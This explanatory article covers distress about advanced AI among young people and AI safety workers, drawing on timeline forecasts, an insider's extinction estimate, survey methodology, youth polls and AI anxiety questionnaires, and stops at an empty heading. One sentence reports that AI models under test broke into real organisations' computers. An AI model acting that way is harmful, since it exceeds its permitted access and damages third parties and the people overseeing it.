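# Psychological distress about advanced AI among young people and AI safety researchers

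## What the distress is about and how it is measured

Psychological distress about advanced AI is the fear, anger, grief, loneliness or loss of purpose that people feel about how AI will affect the world and their own futures. Teenagers and students report it, as do many people who work in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Harm from conversations with chatbots is a separate subject.

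Most of the distress comes from four expectations. Some people expect to lose their work to AI, or never to find any. Some expect the skills they are spending years on to become worthless, which can hurt even a person with a secure income. Others fear that humans will lose control of very capable AI systems, and some think that AI may kill everyone. The term "existential risk" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A person can easily hold one of these expectations without the others. A trainee translator can dread unemployment without believing that AI will kill anybody, and a researcher who takes extinction seriously may have no trouble finding a job.

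### Why people expect these things now

How troubled a person is depends partly on when they expect AI to reach a given level. People who follow AI call such estimates "timelines". The level is often AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", made its well-known timelines much shorter. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI.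 They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues took their main evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues admit that their modelling may contain errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

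The same forecasters had been revising their estimates all year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the forecasters later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In mid-August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had not changed much. The big revision came twelve weeks later. A student who had chosen a degree based on the August forecast had reason to reconsider before the autumn term ended.

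Talk of extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

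Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave in line with human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) includes his full reply. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). He is concerned about later systems that improve themselves.

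That 10% is one man's judgement, and the Axios reporters conceded that nobody outside the companies can check such warnings. Critics accuse the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed security specialists about the summer's incidents, in which AI models being tested broke into real organisations' computers. One said that these had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. Still, someone who hears from a laboratory insider that everybody has a one in ten chance of dying has reason to be upset, whether or not the estimate is reliable.

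### The watchers and the workers

"Young people" here means roughly those from their mid-teens to 30. Few of them have any obvious way to change how AI develops, and a forecast for 2028 concerns a time when they will be in the middle of their degrees or first jobs.

People in AI safety spend their working days on the dangers of AI. Many of them came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in that movement, the host Luisa Rodriguez described feeling that every hour of board games or holiday is an hour not spent on reducing the risk, and the worry that one may be wrong about AI and wasting a career. She said some people put off having children because the next few years could be the ones that matter most. She also remembered a high when she first came to believe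 in these risks, because she had found something important to do. Having a part to play probably protects some people from helplessness, but it also exposes them to guilt that people outside the field have less reason to feel.

The two groups overlap because AI safety is a young field. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risk, factory farming and similar causes. He told Rodriguez that his respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Students also enter AI safety through courses, fellowships and university clubs, and they read what researchers read while still unsure what to do with their lives.

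### From an opinion to a disorder

Reports of "AI anxiety" often combine five different things: an opinion that AI is worrying, an emotion, distress that interferes with life, burnout from work, and a clinical disorder. The same person can experience all five.

In her first year, Hanne ticks "very" on a poll question about how worried she is about AI. Her answer expresses an **opinion**, a judgement about the world, which she may hold with little feeling, the way people hold views on the national debt.

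Someone who reads the November forecast and is frightened all evening, and angry at the companies, is experiencing an **emotion**. AI anxiety is fear or unease about AI, and in research the term usually means a score on a questionnaire. Existential anxiety is broader and need not involve AI. It is anxiety about death, fate, meaninglessness, emptiness, guilt or condemnation. Neither kind of anxiety means that something is wrong with the person. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote on X that the new forecast left him frightened, sad and angry.

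By spring the feeling no longer passes. Hanne sleeps badly, checks her phone for AI news at three in the morning and skips an exam because she expects a machine to be doing the job before she graduates. This is **distress that interferes with life**. She skips the exam out of futility, the sense that effort, study or planning is pointless because AI will overtake it or end it. She also feels alienation, the sense of being cut off from people who do not share or understand one's expectations about AI. When her parents ask about internships, she does not know how to answer. Futility will be hard to measure because dropping a course can be sensible planning if the job really is going away. It looks more like distress when it spreads to things AI does not affect, as when Hanne also stops going to choir.

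Hanne graduates after all and joins an AI safety group. Eighteen months of late nights leave her exhausted, cynical about the group's papers and worse at her job. In ordinary speech this is **burnout**, meaning exhaustion and loss of motivation from prolonged strain at work. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives a stricter definition. It requires chronic workplace stress that the person has not managed successfully, and it has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition and applies the word only to work, so distress from reading forecasts outside work would not count. Surveys use the word more loosely, and Greenberg remarked that it means different things to different people, from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to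 function. Burnout need not involve any fear of AI, and Hanne could have developed it in a job unrelated to AI.

Finally, a doctor diagnoses Hanne with generalised anxiety disorder, a **clinical disorder**, meaning a condition that meets diagnostic criteria. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the diagnosis requires excessive worry about a number of events or activities, on more days than not, for at least six months. The patient must find the worry hard to control and have at least three of six listed symptoms, which include poor sleep, muscle tension and irritability. The condition must also cause significant distress or impairment. The AMA, the American doctors' association, advises ruling out anxiety, mood and adjustment disorders before concluding that someone has burnout, so exhausted researchers who say they have burnout may well be wrong.

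Some of that wording is hard to apply to worry about AI. To call a worry "excessive", a clinician needs some view of how big the danger is, and a worry that would be absurd at odds of one in a million is less obviously absurd at Hubinger's estimate of one in ten. Someone who is miserable with worry about AI but worries about nothing else may also fall outside the definition, because it requires worry about several things.

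Distress does not always progress as it did for Hanne. Some people burn out without ever having been afraid, and others have had an anxiety disorder since childhood and now worry about AI too. Survey results therefore depend on which kind of distress is measured. Greenberg found very few respondents with signs of generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder, but most found their work psychologically challenging. The same survey could accurately be summarised as "workers are mostly well" or "workers are mostly struggling", depending on which of these findings is reported.

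### Who answered, and how sure the number is

Pollsters get the most reliable percentages from a probability sample, in which they select people at random. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) by AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, everyone in the population then has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pollsters can then project the result to that population. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who chose to answer, so its results describe only them. AAPOR's guidance (2022) does not count recruiting through social media and personal networks as probability sampling. Surveys of AI safety workers tend to recruit this way because nobody keeps a full list of people in the field to sample from.

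Even a random sample misses the truth a little by luck, and the margin of error describes by how much. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. Suppose a researcher draws 80 people at random and half of them say that AI makes them anxious. Then 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, and dividing by 80 gives 0.003125. The square root of that is about 0.056, and 1.96 times 0.056 is about 0.11. The margin is 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure plausibly lies anywhere between 39% and 61%. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if the researcher repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin.

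The margin of error is widest when the answer is 50%. For an answer of 10% from the same 80 people, it would be under 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives 3 points for a sample of 1,067 and 8 points for a subgroup of about 160, so a national poll's figure for young adults is much less precise than its figure for the full sample. The margin is wider still when comparing two samples. If two separate random samples of 80 showed anxiety rising from 50% to 60% in a year, the margin on that change would be about 15 points, and the rise could be entirely due to chance.

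These calculations account only for chance differences in who is sampled. They don't account for self-selection, which happens when people choose whether to take part for reasons related to what the survey measures. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in a field are struggling, and someone posts a mental health survey in the field's chat groups. The topic appeals more to people who are struggling, so 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of the rest. That makes 45 replies from people who are struggling and 35 from everyone else, so 56% of respondents are struggling. The formula gives a range of about 45% to 67%, well above the true figure of 30%.

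A bigger survey would not correct this error. With ten times as many people and the same response patterns, the result would still be 56%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It would look more precise without being more accurate. Pew Research Center found virtually no difference in accuracy between opt-in surveys with 8,000 interviews and those with 2,000. A survey can also underestimate exhaustion, because the most exhausted people may ignore it or may have left the field before anyone asked.

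Opt-in polls, which people sign up to take online, often for a small reward, also have a problem with bogus answers, which is worst among the young. Some participants click through without reading, and many of them claim to be under 30. In Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said that they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. An opt-in poll had also found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a random sample. Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* found that errors were on average nearly twice as large for young and for Hispanic respondents as for the general population. A survey that colleagues pass around without payment is less likely to attract fake respondents, but the people who care most about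 the topic are the most likely to answer it.

Polls that use random samples have faults too. Some of the people selected refuse to take part, others can't be reached, and badly worded questions can mislead those who answer. Pew Research Center cites studies of election polls that estimate the average error at closer to 6 percentage points than the 3 implied by a typical margin of error.

A cross-sectional study measures everything once, so it can show little about causes. If the people most afraid of AI are also the most depressed, the fear may have caused the depression, the depression may have made news about AI seem worse, or a worrying temperament may have produced both. Greenberg, who is afraid of what AI might do, says he has had such a temperament all his life. Surveying the same people before and after a shock such as the November forecast could at least show which feeling came first.

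## What opinion polls show about young people

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the spread of AI into everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 31% in 2021. This was the first time a majority of that age group had given this answer.

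### The young caught up

Poll figures for other age groups suggest that young people are not the most afraid of AI.

Share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI, in %:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

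Concern rose sharply at every age between 2022 and 2023. It then levelled off among older people and fell among those aged 50 to 64, but kept rising among under-30s. In 2024 under-30s were the least worried age group, 20 points below people aged 65 and over, who were the most worried. By 2026 that gap had narrowed to 4 points, and under-30s were more worried than people aged 50 to 64.

Some of the movement from year to year is chance. If 500 of the 3,488 respondents were under 30, the margin of error on their 55% would be a little over 4 points, and probably more once Pew had weighted the sample to match the population. The 4-point gap between the youngest and the oldest is too small to interpret, and McClain and Park treat the two groups as level. The small dips among the young in 2022 and 2024 may also be chance, but the rise of 24 points in five years is too large to be.

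On another Pew question, however, young people were the most pessimistic age group. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of those under 30 expected it to be bad for society and 37% expected it to be bad for them personally, compared with 35% and 28% of those 65 and over.

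Much of that difference comes from older people who had no view. Of those aged 65 and over, 29% were unsure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of those under 30. Among people who had a view, the young were only slightly more likely than the old to expect a bad effect on themselves (42% against 39%), but the gap was larger for society (52% against 44%). Young people seem somewhat more pessimistic about what AI will do to the world, but about their own lives they are mainly more likely to have an opinion. At every age, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

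These figures are all American. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared. The American percentages are therefore a poor guide to how worried people are elsewhere, and the age pattern may differ there too.

### Anxiety held steady while anger rose

Pew's question makes people weigh one feeling against another, whereas the polling company Gallup asked about each feeling separately. *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 on how far they agreed with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me". Gallup ran the survey from 24 February to 4 March 2026 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology. Gallup recruits its panel at random. It reached the 695 youngest respondents through parents on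 the panel, so a parent usually knew that the teenager was taking part.

Curiosity was the most common response, at 49%, followed by anxiety at 42%, anger at 31%, excitement at 22% and hopefulness at 18%. People could agree with any number of the statements, and many were probably both curious and anxious.

Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that a year earlier, 36% had been excited, 27% hopeful and 22% angry. These shares changed by 14, 9 and 9 points respectively. The 2026 sample has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so if the 2025 survey was about as precise, a change of more than roughly 5 points is unlikely to be chance.

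The survey found that young people had become angrier and had lost much of their enthusiasm, but about as many were anxious as before. Even so, *ai anxiety core*, an edition of The Up and Up, a newsletter about young people, opened by citing the survey as evidence that teenagers and young adults feel more anxious as AI becomes more pervasive.

Those who use AI a lot feel much better about it. Among daily users, who make up 22% of the sample, 28% were anxious and 18% angry, compared with 60% and 59% among the 19% who never use it. Familiarity may calm people down, but people who dislike or fear AI also have a reason to avoid it, and a cross-sectional survey can't separate the two explanations.

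Even among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points in a year, to 44%, and hopefulness by 11 points, to 38%. Zach Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher who worked on the survey, said in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* that this group had also become angrier, but Gallup's own report, which is the safer source, shows no statistically significant change in their anger or anxiety. Since young people as a whole became angrier, most of the increase probably came from those who use AI less often or not at all.

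Hrynowski's "working theory" of the anger, reported in The 74, is that students near the end of their schooling see AI undermining careers they have already paid to prepare for. The Up and Up reports that people aged 22 and over were more anxious than those aged 14 to 21, which would fit this theory, since the older group is already working or looking for work. *Gen Z is using AI, but doesn’t feel great about it*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, quotes a 19-year-old student who was trying to choose a subject and felt that anything she cared about "has the potential of maybe getting replaced".

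Other young people had different complaints. Some whom the *Times* interviewed disliked the loss of human contact or the spread of misinformation. Readers of The Up and Up wrote in about water use, climate change and not knowing which of their ideas were still their own. One feared "not having time to work in a meaningful career". These readers are a convenience sample, but their responses show that people who tick "anxious" in a poll can have many different worries.

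### Jobs

Pollsters have asked young people about work more than about any other danger from AI. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Here too, young people were catching up with those aged 30 to 64, who were already more pessimistic in 2024 and whose views have changed less since, with between 72% and 74% now expecting fewer jobs. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%. Teenagers also expressed worry about jobs in Pew's February 2026 survey.

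CBS News (2026) found a different age pattern a month before Pew's June survey. In its poll of 2,064 adults, most younger and older people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to. The pollster, YouGov, used an opt-in panel. Such panels are less reliable for young people, so Pew's result deserves more weight. Neither poll supports the idea that young people are far more pessimistic about jobs than older people.

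A forecast about the national job market also differs from a fear about one's own life. A nursing student may expect millions of office jobs to disappear and still feel sure of getting work. The Institute of Politics at Harvard Kennedy School asked more personal questions in November 2025, when it surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29. Its *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing jobs abroad and 31% for immigration.

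That 59% is weaker than it sounds, because most of those respondents considered AI only a minor threat. In the full table of answers from Harvard IOP (2025), 33% called the threat minor, 26% called it major, 23% saw no threat, and 16% didn't know.

The institute also asked respondents whether advances in AI would create opportunities for them or take them away. 44% said take away, 14% said create, and the rest expected no change or were unsure. Women were more pessimistic than men (48% against 40%), Democrats more than Republicans (52% against 37%), and college graduates a little more than people without a degree who were not studying (49% against 42%). A degree does not seem to make people feel safer, perhaps because AI is good at so much of the work graduates do.

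One question was related to the loss of purpose that distressed people often describe. When asked how AI would affect work in the future, 41% of respondents said it would make work less meaningful and 14% said it would make work more meaningful. These answers are predictions about work in general. They do not show how many people suffer from a sense of futility, because someone can expect work to become less meaningful without feeling that their own studies are pointless.

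Harvard asked about the subject again between 30 September and 7 October 2026, in a poll of 2,024 people of the same ages. *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that 64% said AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security. That is 5 points higher than the 2025 figure, but the two figures can't establish a trend because the questions were different. The 2025 poll asked about a threat to job prospects and included "minor" threats in its total, while the 2026 poll asked about a threat to finances and counted only people who called it serious.

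AI's rank among young people's fears depends heavily on what else is on the list. In 2025 it came first, because the alternatives were outsourcing and immigration. In 2026 the alternatives included the cost of living, trade wars and the power of large corporations, and AI ranked below all three. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that 79% called the cost of living a serious threat, and 68% said the same of each of the other two.

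In a Generation Lab poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, conducted in late July and early August 2026, 3% said they had lost a job to AI, and another 24% said someone they knew had. Talev (2026) notes in *Youth poll* that research suggests the actual share of jobs lost to AI is smaller. Employers rarely announce that AI has replaced a worker, and applicants who get no reply have to guess why. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said of blaming AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

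Some young people hold hopes and fears about work at the same time. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, young adults were more likely than older Americans both to worry that AI would replace jobs they depended on and to believe that it would bring economic gains for everyone (YouGov, 2026). A person can consistently expect AI to make the country richer and their own career worse, and may feel bitter about it.

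### Extinction

Polls provide much less evidence about young people's views on the risk of human extinction from AI. The best figures cover adults of all ages, and they vary widely with the wording of the question.

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of them said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. An older YouGov poll of 20,810 US adults asked instead how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). It makes sense that this figure is higher, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned,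 including 14% who were very concerned. Some of the apparent fear of AI may therefore be a more general unease about technology.

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect it to cause human extinction. In June 2026, 71% of US adults told Pew that there would be fewer jobs, while 27% of registered voters had told *The Argument* shortly before that extinction was likely. The comparison is rough because the polls covered different populations, and young people may not divide in the same proportions. People under 30 now answer questions about jobs much as other working-age adults do, but the overall figures don't show whether they are more or less afraid of extinction than older people. They might be more afraid because they have more years to lose and hear more about AI, or less afraid because they use it every day.

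Only 6% of the voters *The Argument* polled put AI among their two most important issues. 25% of the sample thought AI was likely to cause human extinction yet left it off their list, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above AI.

Jain's conclusion that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A list of two voting issues measures what people want from politicians, and a voter who thinks no politician can stop AI has little reason to list it, however frightened they are. For someone struggling to pay rent, the cost of living will take one of the two places anyway. Many respondents may also have agreed with an alarming statement without giving it much thought before or since. The poll can't separate the resigned from the indifferent, and only the resigned are likely to be in distress. But it does show that the 27% is not a count of people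 whose lives have been upset by the prospect of extinction.

All of these extinction figures also predate the surge of attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Harvard conducted its poll only weeks after he resigned, but its 64% figure is about jobs. It is unknown whether more young people are troubled by extinction now than in the spring.

### Can "more concerned than excited" mean distressed?

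Hanne would have told Pew that she was more concerned than excited in her first year, when her worry was only an opinion. She would have given the same answer in the spring, when it was keeping her awake at night. Pew's question does not measure how strongly she feels, how often she worries, or what the worry stops her from doing.

The question asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, so the 55% figure doesn't show how distressed they are. It includes calm people, such as someone who is mildly uneasy about AI but finds it boring and is therefore more concerned than excited. It also leaves out some people who are not calm, since a researcher who is thrilled by the science and terrified of the outcome may well pick "equally".

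The share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI can also rise without anyone becoming more afraid. If a young man loses his enthusiasm for chatbots while his worries stay the same, he may move from "equally" to "more concerned". Pew's figure for the under-30s rose from 47% to 55% between June 2025 and June 2026, and shifts like this probably account for part of the rise. In Gallup's two surveys, which cover a slightly earlier period and include teenagers, excitement fell sharply while anxiety stayed the same. The increase in anger could also have pushed some people towards "concerned", but anger at AI companies is different from fear of the future, even if they often go together.

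"Concerned" is a mild word. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to describe their feelings about advances in AI, choosing as many descriptions as they liked, and the most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "sceptical" (38%). People who are cautious and sceptical about a new product are not usually distressed. Talev reports that 71% of respondents to Generation Lab's poll, all under 35, were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. The most concerned group in Pew's table is people aged 65 and over, few of whom have a career ahead of them that AI could harm. Many are presumably thinking of society or their grandchildren, which is a good reason for concern, but such concern is more a judgement than a symptom of distress.

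Gallup's 42% is a better starting point, because "anxious" does name an emotion, but it still combines people who felt briefly uneasy when they read the question with people who can't sleep. Another Harvard poll, the Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), shows how much that matters. In March and April, pollsters asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 how often nine symptoms of depression had bothered them over the previous two weeks. Of these, 40% had felt down, depressed or hopeless on at least several days, but only 7% had felt that way nearly every day. A yes-or-no question about feeling down would not have distinguished that 7% from the others who said yes.

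Those answers also show why it is hard to blame AI for young people's low spirits. The survey had no question about AI, and when respondents named, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most, the economy and war led the list. AI was not listed separately in the results, although housing and crime were, at 1% each. Young Americans have become gloomier about more than AI. *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction* (Selker, 2026) reports that the share who are hopeful about the nation's future fell from 55% in 2021 to about one in four in 2026. Over the same five years, concern about AI among people of that age rose by 24 points. Polls that question different people each year can't show whether either change contributed to the other.

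The same Harvard survey has a good model for measuring whether a worry interferes with life, though it asks about crime rather than AI. In the survey, 62% of respondents called crime and disorder in communities an urgent crisis or a serious issue. The pollsters then asked how often thoughts about personal safety made it harder to focus on work, school or daily activities. Only 8% answered "often" or "all the time", and another 22% "sometimes". The drop from 62% to 8% may not be the same for AI, which is harder to avoid than crime. But pollsters would learn more about distress by asking the second question about AI than from six years of asking whether people are more concerned than excited about it.

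## What psychological questionnaires show

Pollsters usually ask one question about how people feel about AI, while psychologists ask several, add up the answers, and compare the total with scores for depression or worry about work. The usual questionnaire is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang tested in Taiwan and published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Its largest group of questions is about having to learn to use AI, which probably frightens students less now that so many of them use it every week.

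### What the AI Anxiety Scale covers

People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Totals run from 21 to 147, and someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 84. The statements fall into four groups:

| Group | Items | What the statements are about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI, its special features, its particular functions, how it works and how to interact with it; taking a course on developing it; reading the manual; failing to keep up with its progress |
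| Job replacement | 6 | AI making people dependent; making them lazier; replacing humans; humanlike robots taking jobs; losing some of one's own ability to reason; AI replacing jobs |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse of AI; various problems it might bring; AI getting out of control and malfunctioning; robots becoming autonomous |
| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanlike machines eerie, finding them intimidating, and being scared of them without knowing why |

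"Sociotechnical blindness" is the designers' term for overlooking how much AI systems depend on people.

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) lists all 21 statements in the scale. None mentions extinction or death, and none describes futility. Three come close. One is about AI replacing humans, which could mean taking their jobs or replacing humanity altogether. Another is about AI getting out of control, but the added words "and malfunction" make it sound more like an industrial accident than a takeover. The third is about robots becoming autonomous.

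Only two of the six statements in the job replacement group mention jobs, and neither mentions the respondent's own, so a study that uses only some of the six may not measure worry about jobs. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave 109 Greek pupils aged 16 the learning statements and three of the job replacement statements after several hours of lessons with ChatGPT. The pupils averaged 3.09 out of 7 on learning and 4.07 on job replacement, and Sivenas concluded that they worried about their future employment. They may well do so, but their answers don't show it, because the three job replacement statements were about dependence, laziness and AI replacing humans. The pupils agreed most with the one about laziness.

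Because the learning group makes up so much of the total, the scale can rank someone who never thinks about the future of AI above someone who is very worried about it. In the spring when she couldn't sleep, Hanne might have answered 7 to ten of the statements. But she uses AI comfortably for her coursework, so she would have answered 1 to the eight statements about learning and the three about humanlike machines. Her total would be 81, just below the midpoint. Her grandfather never thinks about the future of AI, but he dreads manuals and finds robots creepy. If he answered 7 to those eleven statements and 1 to the other ten, he would score 87.

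### How anxious the average German is

In January 2025, Hajek and colleagues gave the scale to 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74 to find out what a normal score is. A market research company recruited them from an online panel, using quotas to match the German population by age, sex and region, but they are not a probability sample.

The average score was 69.6, or 3.3 per statement, so the typical respondent leaned towards disagreeing. The most anxious tenth scored 112 or more, which is at least 5.3 per statement. The least anxious tenth scored 22 or less, which means they strongly disagreed with almost every statement. Some of them may simply have clicked "1" throughout, since the survey took about 34 minutes, respondents were paid in reward points, and quality control removed only two people. The survey may also have missed some anxious people because, as Hajek and colleagues point out, people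 who fear technology are less likely to join an online panel.

Germans aged 60 and over scored highest, at 72.6. Those under 30 averaged 70.1, and people in their thirties and forties scored lowest, at about 66.5. American polls have also tended to find the most concern among the oldest people. But the gap between the oldest and youngest Germans is only 2.5 points, and even with random samples of this size, a gap of up to about 3.4 points could be due to chance. The German data are therefore not good evidence that young adults are either more or less anxious than people aged 60 and over.

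Retired people averaged 75.0 and full-time employees 65.9. This difference makes more sense for a scale with eight statements about learning to use new technology than for one that mainly measures fear for one's career, because retired people have no job to lose.

Nobody has established a score above which AI anxiety counts as a problem. Researchers can therefore use this scale to compare groups, but not to say what percentage of students "suffer from AI anxiety".

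Averages also differ widely between countries. The original Taiwanese sample averaged 91.4, more than 20 points above the German one, although Wang and Wang published their results years before the recent surge in AI. Hajek and colleagues suggest that culture and age explain the difference, since about 90% of the Taiwanese respondents were 40 or younger. Age can't be the main reason, because Germans under 30 scored almost the same as Germans overall.

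### Students worried about their careers

The highest average among the student studies comes from Jordan, where more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed in early 2025. AL-Nasa’h, Al-Tarawneh and Alhwayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, surveyed 820 engineering and information technology students at four universities in February 2025. The students averaged 5.26 per statement, which would put the typical respondent close to the most anxious tenth of Germans. AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.68 with concern about future careers. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise in perfect step.)

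These numbers look too tidy. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was only 0.32 points per statement, compared with about 1.55 in Germany. If the scores followed the usual bell curve, about 95% of the students averaged between 4.6 and 5.9, so hardly any of the 820 were relaxed about AI or terrified of it. The study also reports a correlation of −0.93 between career concern and "digital well-being", which is stronger than questionnaires of this reliability normally produce. AL-Nasa’h and colleagues share their data only on request. Until someone else has checked the data, the Jordanian results deserve little weight.

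Medical imaging students have reason to worry about AI, because AI systems already read scans. For *Latent profile analysis of AI anxiety among medical imaging students*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 of them at one college in Sichuan, China, in March and April 2026. On a version of the scale with answers from 1 to 5, the average was 3.11, close to the middle. AI anxiety correlated with anxiety about future employment at 0.74, which is very high for two psychological questionnaires.

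The correlation may be that high because the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. The employment questionnaire includes four statements about whether AI and other changes could make one's career replaceable, but when Lei and colleagues removed them, the correlation hardly changed. They then ran a stricter test, which treats two questionnaires as separate measures only if each underlying trait explains more of the variance in its own statements than it shares with the other trait. The questionnaires failed this test, because the traits shared 63% of their variance, while AI anxiety explained 42% of the variance in its own statements and employment anxiety explained 47%. A student who is anxious about finding work will probably score high on both questionnaires, so a high "AI anxiety" score doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

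Lei and colleagues sorted the students statistically into three groups and labelled 23% of them "high" in AI anxiety, meaning only that they were higher than the other students at the same college. Each extra point of employment anxiety multiplied a student's odds of being in the high group rather than the medium one by 45. The overlap between the two anxieties also explains why this figure is so large. Lei and colleagues describe the high group as "requiring intensive intervention", although they did not measure depression, sleep or how well students were coping with their studies.

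In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students at the University of Toronto how far they agreed that they were stressed or anxious about their career prospects because of AI. They used this question instead of the anxiety scale. The average answer was 4.54 out of 7, a little above neutral.

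Only 28 students answered, and they were recruited through flyers and word of mouth, so their average of 4.54 is weak evidence about computer science students in general. Twelve students chose exactly 4, the neutral answer, while five chose something lower and 11 something higher. To produce that average, those 11 must have averaged at least 5.8. So a sizeable minority was very anxious, most of the others were neutral, and perhaps hardly anyone felt the mild unease that the average suggests.

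Farooqi and colleagues also interviewed 25 of the students, and something like futility does appear in those interviews. A first-year student who saw AI replacing entry-level jobs said of the degree, "is this even worth it?" Six of the seven international students said they were under pressure to find work so that they could stay in Canada. AI makes this existing problem worse for them, and a questionnaire score can't separate distress about AI from distress about needing work to stay.

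### The link with depression

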